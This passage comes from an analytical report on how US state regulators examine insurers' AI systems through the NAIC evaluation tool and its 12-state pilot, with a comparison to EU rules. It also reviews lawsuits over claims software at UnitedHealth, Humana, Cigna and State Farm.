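In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems and models in each area of its business. The forecast belongs under utilization review. The insurer also reports how many of its models have a "direct consumer impact," meaning that they augment or automate decisions. A model augments a decision if it suggests an answer, and automates a decision if no person is involved. A model that provides information without suggesting an answer only supports a decision and does not count. The insurer could argue that "17 days" is just information and report no models with direct consumer impact in utilization review.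 But if its nurses treat day 17 as the day to stop paying, the model is suggesting an answer. Examiners may use Exhibit A to decide whether to ask anything more, so classifying the model as support could end the inquiry.

Examiners can also request an inventory that rates each model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any controls. A doctor's signature on every denial is a control, so it shouldn't lower the rating. However, the supplement takes its definition of inherent risk from financial examinations, where it means a risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting." An insurer could read this as covering only its own losses and not those of patients.

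Exhibit B covers governance. The insurer submits its written AI program or completes a checklist, giving the document and page number for each policy. In the narrative version, the insurer also explains, for systems that affect consumers directly, whether a person is involved, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. If the insurer cut its nurses from 100 to 40 when it bought the forecasting model, the examiner has good reason to ask about caseloads.

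Exhibit C covers high-risk models, but the insurer sets the criteria for high risk. For each model, the insurer provides the version, vendor, date of the last test and known limitations. The insurer also states whether it can modify the model and, where the law permits, whether any regulator has acted against the insurer over the model. If a model's forecast relies on past patient stays, a candid answer about limitations would mention that insurers may have cut some of those stays short.

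Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, from aerial images to voice analysis, with space for others. The insurer marks the ones its model uses and says whether they came from its own records or a vendor. In this case, it might mark age, medical data and household composition. The examiner could then ask whether patients who live with a relative get shorter forecasts, and whether anyone checked that the relative can provide care.

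### The 12-state pilot

California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin tested the supplement from March to September 2026. The pilot grew beyond the ten companies regulators had expected. Most states chose between one and ten insurers and two chose more than ten, according to the March minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). If every state contacted at least one company, the states made at least 32 inquiries. The minutes do not name the companies, but these included more life, home and auto insurers than health insurers, so the pilot probably provided less information about prior authorization than about pricing.

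Some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate survey. Pennsylvania used them in financial analysis and Iowa in financial examinations. The regulators met almost weekly to compare experiences and receive training in data science. By late May they had found that AI use varied widely between companies and that some questions and definitions were unclear.

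*What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, advised insurers to treat a regulator's request like the early stage of an examination, because their answers could affect what regulators look at next. But it also reported that some regulators had promised not to use the pilot to check compliance. Such a promise may encourage franker answers, but it makes regulators less likely to act on the problems insurers disclose.

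Based on the pilot, Version 5 added an explicit request for a model inventory, questions about explaining models and overseeing vendors, and a definition of agentic AI. It also separated the generalized linear models (GLMs) used in pricing from generative AI and other machine learning. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described this as broadening the pilot's scope.

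The working group planned two more rounds of public comment and a vote at the NAIC's fall 2026 meeting. There seems to be no public report of adoption by early December.

### Objections from insurers and consumers

In December 2025, trade groups for most of the industry complained in a joint letter that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no fixed length, and that companies could be penalized for what they disclosed. The groups wanted participation to be voluntary and the answers to be used only to improve the questionnaire. Regulators gave the pilot an end date but left each state free to require participation. This was reasonable because insurers with poor records of their models would be the least likely to volunteer.

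Insurers also worried about confidentiality and about answering the same questions in several states. The commissioners of Pennsylvania and Iowa replied that they would use examination powers that keep the answers confidential. The working group's chair promised that the pilot states would coordinate as much as possible, according to the NAIC's February 2026 minutes.

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) sent the most detailed objections in July 2026, and regulators accepted some of them.

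| ACLI's request | Version 5 |
|---|---|
| Exclude GLMs and other transparent models | Insurers count GLMs in separate columns |
| Exclude fixed rules and formulas | An AI "model" must learn from data, but an AI "system" need not |
| Drop Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Exhibit D stays, but regulators can adapt it |
| Remove legal and compliance tools from Exhibit A | No longer listed |
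| Let companies reuse answers in other states | Regulators may accept an earlier answer if it is still current |

A GLM's formula can be transparent and still contain an unfair surcharge, and states with weaker rate review may never have checked it. This weakens ACLI's argument that regulators already understand GLMs and review them in other ways. The compromise on fixed rules also leaves a gap for systems like Cigna's PxDx, which compares billing codes with a list. An insurer might have to count PxDx as an AI system, but it wouldn't qualify as an AI model because it doesn't learn from data, so it would be missing from the columns on direct consumer impact and probably from Exhibit C.

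Some comments were favorable. In its *Exposure Draft of AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025), the American Academy of Actuaries welcomed the first draft as a structured but flexible basis for regulators and expected that a consistent questionnaire would also help insurers.

Consumer representatives were more concerned about what happens after an insurer installs a model. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, warned that an insurer can lose the knowledge of the people who used to do the work by hand. He also said insurers need a clear process for cases that the model can't handle well. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC replied that good governance includes ongoing training. Training helps with the loss of knowledge, but even a well-trained nurse can't correct a mistake in an unusual case if the software never refers the case to her. The question in version 5 about how insurers find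 and resolve exceptions addresses that problem more directly.

### Vendors and the proposed registry

An insurer is responsible for a vendor's model even if it can't see how the model works. If the vendor changes its model for forecasting nursing stays, the insurer may keep relying on tests of the old version. AM Best's Edin Imsirovic told regulators in August that an insurer should understand how a vendor's system behaves, be able to test and stop it, and know how hard it would be to replace. He said insurers can find it hard to get contracts that give them testing rights and notice of updates. A small insurer with little bargaining power may have to accept the vendor's terms or do without the product.

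The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association asked regulators to respect the confidentiality terms in insurers' contracts with AI vendors, as BenefitsPRO (2025) reported. A private contract shouldn't prevent a regulator from using its examination powers, or any insurer could avoid scrutiny by promising its vendor secrecy. But an insurer can't hand over information its vendor never gave it.

Examining insurers one at a time is also an inefficient way to check a vendor that many of them share. If 40 home insurers buy the same roof score, and the score wrongly counts solar panels as damage, each insurer may see only a few odd cases. A regulator who examined the vendor could find the fault once and alert all 40.

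Another NAIC working group has proposed registering vendors directly. It released a draft framework for third-party data and models in December 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). The version under discussion in August 2026 covered pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and auto policies. The NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026) summarizes the objections in 11 comment letters:

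- Vendors would have to attest to compliance that they can't control.
- Confidentiality protections are uncertain and differ between states.
- Registration may not really be voluntary if regulators restrict the use of unregistered products.
- The draft needs an objective definition of a "material change" to a model.
- The process would duplicate existing filings.

The first objection is partly right. A vendor that sells a roof score for choosing which houses to inspect can't guarantee that no insurer will use it to set prices, but the vendor can attest to how it trained and tested the score. Regulators could also settle the fourth objection with a numerical threshold, for example by treating a change as material if it moves more than 5% of customers into a different price class.

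The working group hoped to have the framework ready for adoption in the fall. Even if the NAIC adopts it, the registry won't cover vendors of claims tools or health insurance models, so the company that supplies the nursing-stay forecast would not have to register.

### What documents can and can't reveal

Documents can show an examiner that nobody has tested a model for two years, that a vendor contract has no audit rights, or that the inventory omits software mentioned in the insurer's denial letters. They are weaker evidence that controls work. Imsirovic noted that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. He suggested asking for cases in which monitoring led the insurer to change a threshold or limit a model's use, and cases in which a person overruled the software. But an insurer can pick its best example, and one reversed denial doesn't show how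 often reviewers catch mistakes.

Documents also go out of date. The insurance lawyer Scott Kosnoff warned regulators about "human drift," in which reviewers under time pressure start to cut corners and rely too much on the machine. The written procedure stays the same while this happens.

A system's behavior can also change without a new version of its model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks after researchers increased the models' computing budget tenfold without retraining them. An insurer could likewise give a claims system permission to issue payments without changing the version number in Exhibit C.

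None of the exhibits requires data on individual decisions. In the nursing-stay example, the examiner wouldn't learn how many patients lost coverage on the forecast date, how many of them still needed care, or whether the errors fell mainly on one racial group. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written by a software vendor, suggests measures that would provide some of this evidence for automated claims letters, such as how often reviewers correct a draft and what they change. The vendor has a commercial interest in regulators finding such products easy to check, but an examiner could ask for these figures today.

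State examiners can already review samples of claim files in a market conduct examination. The NAIC's handbook for these examinations uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims, but an insurer can meet that benchmark in a sample of all claims even if many of its denials are wrong. For example, if an insurer handles 100,000 claims, denies 5,000 of them, 1,000 wrongly, and makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 1% across all claims but 20% among denials.

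errors among all claims: 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1%

errors among denials: 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20%

A random sample of 100 claims would contain about five denials, one of them wrong, and the insurer would pass easily, whereas a sample of 100 denials would contain about 20 wrong ones. An examiner should therefore sample the denials in which a model played a part and use the supplement to identify the model.

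No public enforcement action seems to have resulted from the pilot. The NAIC (2026) noted in its plan that the pilot did not prevent states from taking other action on AI. Examination files are confidential, so a regulator may have made an insurer correct a model without the public knowing. Policyholders whose claims the model had denied might not know about the correction either.

### The federal order against state AI laws

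On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks to limit state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to consider using discretionary funding to discourage such laws. Congress had already declined to ban these laws temporarily. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but leave states free to enforce generally applicable consumer protection laws. It also recommended relying on each sector's existing regulators instead of creating a new federal regulator for AI.

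The order has had little visible effect on insurance rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the recommendations don't bind anyone. The NAIC's pilot began three months after the order, and Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, defended the states' work as "necessary, effective and consistent with federal law." *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that by June, states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled.

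The McCarran-Ferguson Act gives state insurance law some protection from federal preemption that other state laws lack, but Congress could still pass an AI law that specifically covers insurance. The NAIC bulletin would then probably be safer from preemption than Colorado's 2021 law, because the bulletin relies on rules that apply equally to human and automated decisions. Colorado's outcome test is tied to outside data and models, so it is easier to describe as an AI law.

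### The European Union's design

The European Union places legal duties on the developer of a model as well as on the insurer. Its AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Before selling such a system, the developer must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The developer normally assesses its own compliance and then registers the system in an EU database. Before using the system, an insurer must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. A customer can ask for an explanation of an adverse decision.

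These duties would reduce the vendor problem because insurers would not have to negotiate for basic documentation. But nobody knows yet how well they work. According to the National Law Review, an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

The high-risk category also leaves out home and auto insurance, and it covers underwriting and pricing but not claims. A European equivalent of the nursing-stay forecast would probably fall outside it if a private insurer used the forecast only to decide claims. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI systems outside the category. Like the NAIC bulletin, the opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new requirements. It advises national supervisors to expect insurers to treat customers fairly, use good data, keep records,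 explain outcomes, maintain human oversight and use reliable systems, in proportion to the risk. After two years, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors apply the opinion.

The EU and the NAIC may also treat older pricing formulas differently. EIOPA has examined whether to exclude GLMs and similar models from the high-risk category. According to ACLI's summary of EIOPA's analysis, the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the type of model. If the EU adopts the exclusion, a life insurer could avoid the high-risk duties by pricing with a GLM, even if one of the model's factors acts as a proxy for ethnicity. A US examiner using version 5 would still count the model in Exhibit A and could ask what data went into it.

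## Lawsuits over algorithmic decisions

State examiners mostly see what an insurer writes about its own software. Customers who sue can get a court to order the release of internal records, but only if the case survives the insurer's motion to dismiss. In the main suits over claims software, surviving that motion has depended on whether the plaintiffs could point to a promise the insurer broke.

### Two obstacles in Medicare Advantage

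*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* and *Barrows v. Humana* both concern nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long patients will stay in nursing facilities. In late 2023, patients and their families sued both insurers under state law, alleging that the forecasts had replaced doctors' judgment. The plaintiffs faced two obstacles in federal law.

The first is exhaustion, which requires anyone whose claim "arises under" the Medicare Act to go through the Medicare appeals process and get a final decision before going to court. This includes state-law claims that are "inextricably intertwined" with a decision about benefits. None of the plaintiffs had finished the process.

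The second is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Until 2003, the Medicare Act overrode state rules on Medicare Advantage plans only if they were inconsistent with federal standards. Congress then removed the inconsistency requirement, so the federal standards now override all state laws on these plans except those on licensing and solvency.

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim. So neither of the rulings below is a finding that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

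### How two courts separated process from benefits

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs argued that they were challenging how the company made its decisions, not the denials themselves. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this distinction in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He found that they were really complaining about the denial of coverage, so all seven of their claims required exhaustion of administrative remedies.

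Tunheim then excused the plaintiffs from this requirement. Courts consider whether a claim is collateral to (separate from) the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause harm that a later payment couldn't repair, and whether further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the claims were not collateral but met the other two conditions. Some patients who went without care allegedly got worse or died. UnitedHealth also allegedly renewed denials and paid claims that reached late-stage appeals, which would keep patients from ever getting a final decision. The federal appeals court that covers Minnesota has not settled whether plaintiffs must meet all three conditions, so UnitedHealth may be able to challenge the waiver later.

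Tunheim dismissed five claims as preempted and kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions on their care. A court does not need to apply Medicare's coverage rules to decide whether the company kept that promise. Tunheim later clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents' terms.

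Humana tried to use this ruling in its own case. Its *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) called the Minnesota suit "nearly-identical" and endorsed the view that every claim was intertwined with benefits. In August 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky disagreed with that view. The plaintiffs said they had paid for individual assessment by medical professionals and received a cheaper substitute. They could prove this without showing that any denial was wrong, and their proposed class for the contract claims included people who had never submitted a claim. The court held that such a challenge to the process does not require exhaustion, but a demand for damages over a benefit decision does. It then waived exhaustion wherever it was required, for much the same reasons as the Minnesota court.

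| | *Lokken* (Minnesota) | *Barrows* (Kentucky) |
|---|---|---|
| Are the claims intertwined with benefits? | Yes, all of them | Mostly not |
| Exhaustion | Required but waived | Waived where required |
| Contract and good faith | Proceed | Proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Proceeds |
| Fraud | Not in the amended complaint | Proceeds |
| State unfair-practices laws | Preempted | Preempted |

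The courts split on unjust enrichment, a claim that a company unfairly kept money, because the plaintiffs had framed it differently. The Minnesota plaintiffs based it on medical payments that UnitedHealth had withheld, and Medicare's rules determine what a plan must pay for. In Kentucky, the claim concerned premiums paid for a service that Humana allegedly didn't provide. The Kentucky court listed this claim as preempted in one sentence of its opinion, but let it proceed in both its analysis and its final order.

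Humana also argued that CMS already polices misleading plan documents. The court answered that CMS would never review Humana's conduct if no patient could finish the appeals process. This answer is weak because CMS can act against a misleading document without waiting for an appeal. An appeals court may take Humana's argument more seriously.

This framing has a drawback for patients. Suppose UnitedHealth stopped covering a patient's nursing stay on day 17. The surviving legal claims depend on whether a physician or software made that decision, not on whether she still needed care on day 18. She could lose her case if a physician decided badly and win it if software decided well. An insurer could also protect itself from future suits by disclosing in its plan documents that software may help decide members' claims. Members would be better informed, but the decisions might be no more accurate.

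### The records UnitedHealth had to produce

Once a case survives dismissal, each side can demand evidence from the other in a process called discovery. UnitedHealth asked in August 2025 for discovery to begin with whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny nursing care to the named plaintiffs. It planned to seek judgment on that question before anyone examined its treatment of other patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused the request. Her March ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), then determined what the company had to produce.

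| Subject | Must produce | May withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Claims policies and training | Skilled nursing, from January 2017 | Inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care |
| Money | Records on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
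| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records of care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Discipline records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | – |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other AI tools |

The staff records may be the most useful, because they could show whether coordinators suffered for missing the 1% target that STAT reported.

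Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to identify the medical directors and coordinators who decided to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. The company had said naming everyone involved would mean listing thousands of people. If the lawyers choose the 300 at random and can establish how staff handled each case, they could estimate the share of cases involving a given practice to within about six percentage points.

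The contract theory also limits the evidence the plaintiffs can get. Elkins was not persuaded that nH Predict's data and code were relevant to whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Without the data and code, the plaintiffs' experts can't rerun the forecasts or check whether the tool was trained on stays that insurers had already cut short. The case may therefore end without anyone testing the tool's accuracy, even though it is the lawsuit most often cited as proof that the tool is inaccurate.

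Discovery has also narrowed some allegations. UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence that it does, so Elkins excluded those facilities. But she also cited the Senate subcommittee's report for the claim that UnitedHealth's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. She was deciding which documents were relevant and did not rule on what caused the increase.

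UnitedHealth's account has also become more detailed. According to the February 2025 ruling, the company denied "any use" of nH Predict, but by 2026 its filings described how care coordinators use the tool's forecast. The earlier denial may have referred only to coverage decisions, which the company has consistently said its medical directors make. After the ruling, the company called the suit's claims "unfounded allegations," according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

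### Damages based on premiums

Plaintiffs can recover little for a broken promise unless they can put a dollar amount on the harm. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have proposed two measures of damages. One is compensation for losses caused by the alleged breaches, and the other is the amount that all members overpaid because they were promised review by clinicians and allegedly didn't get it.

The two measures would compensate different people. Suppose a patient paid $12,000 for a month of nursing care after a wrongful denial, and an expert values the promised review at $3 per member per month. The overpayment measure would give her $36 for that year and the same amount to every member who never filed a claim, for a total of $36 million per million members. This measure is easier to apply to a large group because nobody has to examine individual medical files.

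It is harder to apply to Medicare Advantage, where many members pay no premium for their plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) explains how the pricing works. Each year, a plan submits a bid to CMS with its projected monthly cost per member, and CMS compares the bid with a county benchmark. If the bid is higher, members or other sources, such as the government, pay the excess. If it is lower, the plan returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits.

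Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the plan bids $960, leaving $40 to divide. If an accurate bid would have been $940, there would have been $60 to divide. A member with no premium would not have overpaid directly but might have lost some extra benefits, such as dental care. In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked for all of UnitedHealth's bids since 2017 and for documents on how it predicted the use of post-acute care in those bids.

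UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from revising rates that a regulator has approved. It argued that the plaintiffs did not reveal until April 2026 that they were challenging approved rates. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) traces the overpayment theory back to the original 2023 complaint and argues that the company waited too long. The plaintiffs were right that the overpayment theory was not new, but their demand for nine years of bids made its conflict with CMS's approval much clearer.

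On September 1, Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defense but did not decide whether it will succeed (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The plaintiffs cite an earlier insurance case in which Judge Tunheim held that the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had not disclosed to the regulator. If he applies the same reasoning here, the result may depend on what UnitedHealth told CMS about how it would review claims.

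### Can one case cover every patient?

Both Medicare suits are proposed class actions. A judge must certify a class before the named plaintiffs can represent its other members. To get damages for the class, the plaintiffs normally have to show that shared questions outweigh individual ones. UnitedHealth argues that certification would be inappropriate.

The company's best argument is probably that physicians handled each patient differently. Suppose it ended coverage for 10,000 patients, and physicians followed the forecast without real review in 3,000 of those cases. The plaintiffs could prove that the practice existed and still be unable to say which 3,000 patients it affected. If the company kept a log of what each reviewer opened and changed, it would help identify them.

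A case that did not involve AI shows how this can fail. In March 2026, another judge of the same Minnesota court refused to certify a class of patients seeking coverage of HIV prevention from a UnitedHealth unit. The patients' expert had tried to identify class members by inferring from claims data why doctors had ordered certain tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). The judge found that the method was not rigorous enough.

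The overpayment theory avoids this problem because every member with the same plan document received the same promise, but it exposes plaintiffs to the filed-rate defense. A theory based on denied care avoids that defense but raises individual medical questions and, under the Kentucky court's reasoning, requires exhaustion or a waiver.

In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' motion to certify a class. In September, Elkins postponed one of the plaintiffs' expert deadlines by a month and told the parties to propose new dates for others, so the motion may come later. Under the May schedule, the case would be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

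### Cigna's batch denials

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, concerns PxDx, a system that matches billing codes against a list so that Cigna's doctors can deny mismatches in batches. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the suit. The main claims he let proceed are under ERISA, the federal law on private employers' health plans, which requires a plan to follow its own terms. The wording of the plan documents mattered, as it did in Minnesota, because the plaintiffs say these documents reserve decisions on medical necessity for a medical director.

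Cigna argues that a medical director signs every denial and that PxDx only sorts claims. The parties therefore dispute whether a doctor who signs a batch without opening the files has made the decision that the plan requires, and the court has not yet made a final ruling. The fact that PxDx doesn't use machine learning does little to help Cigna, because a doctor can fail to review a claim whether a simple list or an advanced model selected it.

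*Snyder v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in Connecticut, challenges the same process. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) filed in August, the parties to the California case reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. They had agreed to use the same search terms and document-review software as in *Snyder*, and to question each Cigna witness only once for both cases. Sharing this work saves money and reduces the risk of conflicting testimony, but the two judges could still reach different conclusions about PxDx.

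Only two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, remained in the California case by then. An April *Minute Order* (2026) had set an October 15 deadline for their class-certification motion. Because Cigna's last corporate representative was not due to testify until mid-October, the August filing proposed October 29 instead. It is unclear whether the plaintiffs filed by that date. Even if they did, the proposed schedule gives Cigna until January 11, 2027 to respond and the plaintiffs until March 15 to reply, so a ruling is unlikely before the spring.

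The remedy may also be difficult to apply to a class. In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California limited class-wide orders to reprocess claims. Patients generally have to show that they might have received benefits under a correct review. If Cigna's doctors signed 1,000 denials without reading the files, and the plan would never have covered 800 of those tests, the other 200 patients would have a much stronger case for reprocessing, but someone would first have to identify them.

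### Race and claims at State Farm

*Huskey v. State Farm* concerns a different alleged harm, racial discrimination. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued in December 2022 after a dispute over storm damage to her home. She and another homeowner allege that State Farm screens claims for fraud with software whose inputs act as proxies for race, so that Black customers face more scrutiny and longer delays. State Farm denies discriminating.

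The main evidence in the complaint is a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, roughly 650 of them white and 150 Black. Black customers were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork and 20% more likely to report at least three contacts with the company before it resolved their claim. White customers more often had their claims settled within a month.

Respondents reported their own race, so the survey avoids the errors of estimating it from names and addresses. But with 150 Black respondents, the margin of error for a percentage in that group is about eight points. Customers also relied on memory, and their claims may have differed in size or type. Most importantly, the survey can't show whether software, an adjuster or the nature of the damage caused the extra paperwork.

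Judge Virginia Kendall ruled in September 2023 that the evidence was enough for the suit to continue. She dismissed claims under two provisions of the Fair Housing Act but kept one under a third, which bans discrimination in services connected with housing. The plaintiffs had identified a practice, a racial gap and a plausible link between them, but they will have to prove that link to win. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a disparate-impact claim based on a racial gap fails unless the plaintiff identifies a policy that causes the gap.

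Records of the software's scores could supply that proof. Suppose the software flagged 30% of Black customers' claims and 20% of white customers' claims for the same kind of damage, and flagged claims took a month longer. An expert could measure how much of the delay came from the flags. If the delays were just as unequal among claims the software never flagged, something else, perhaps adjusters or contractors, would probably be the cause.

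The case moved into discovery after the ruling. No court appears to have certified a class or decided whether State Farm's software treats Black customers worse.

### The housing department's rule

In January 2026, the federal housing department (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact rule, which sets out the three-step test for unequal effects, and leaving the subject to the courts. It is unclear whether HUD has completed the withdrawal.

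Removing the rule would not end *Huskey*, because the plaintiffs are suing under the Fair Housing Act itself, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows claims based on discriminatory effects. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois had accepted such claims in 1977, 36 years before HUD issued its first rule on them.

The withdrawal could still make such cases harder to win. Courts would have to define more of the test themselves, and they could disagree about who must prove that a fairer alternative exists. That burden matters in a dispute over fraud software because the insurer has the data needed to build and test an alternative. State Farm may also argue on appeal that the 2015 decision rested on the wording of other parts of the act, not on the provision that allowed *Huskey* to proceed. HUD's rule made clear that disparate impact applies to that provision too.

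If HUD pulled back, more enforcement would also be left to people who can find a lawyer. The survey in *Huskey* required money and expertise that an individual homeowner rarely has.

### Delay, secrecy and settlement

These lawsuits have already forced insurers to explain their systems in more detail than they volunteered to customers. For example, the account of UnitedHealth's care coordinators and physicians comes from a court filing. Some of the records could also show things that aren't in public data, such as how much naviHealth expected to save and whether it punished employees who departed from the forecast.

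But most of this material isn't public. Companies usually produce documents under confidentiality orders, and outsiders see a document only if a party files it in court unsealed. Cigna's 2.1 million pages may contain clear proof for either side, but its other customers would not know. Regulators don't automatically get copies either.

The process is also slow. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, UnitedHealth missed the first deadline for producing the records Elkins had ordered and got another month, citing the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. By August 2026, almost three years after the suit began, nobody had testified in a fact deposition (questioning under oath before trial). By then, estates had replaced Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull, who were plaintiffs in their own names in the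 February 2025 ruling.

Allegations can circulate as if they were findings. In September 2026, social media posts presented the UnitedHealth suit as breaking news about an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, pointed out in the newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the figure came from the plaintiffs.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict or PxDx replaced a doctor's judgment in any of these cases, or whether relying on either tool broke a contract or a plan's terms. The companies can prevent such a ruling by settling. A settlement could pay patients sooner and require better reviews, but it would normally include no admission of fault, and the evidence could stay confidential. Other insurers would learn what the settlement cost but still wouldn't know which uses of the software are lawful.
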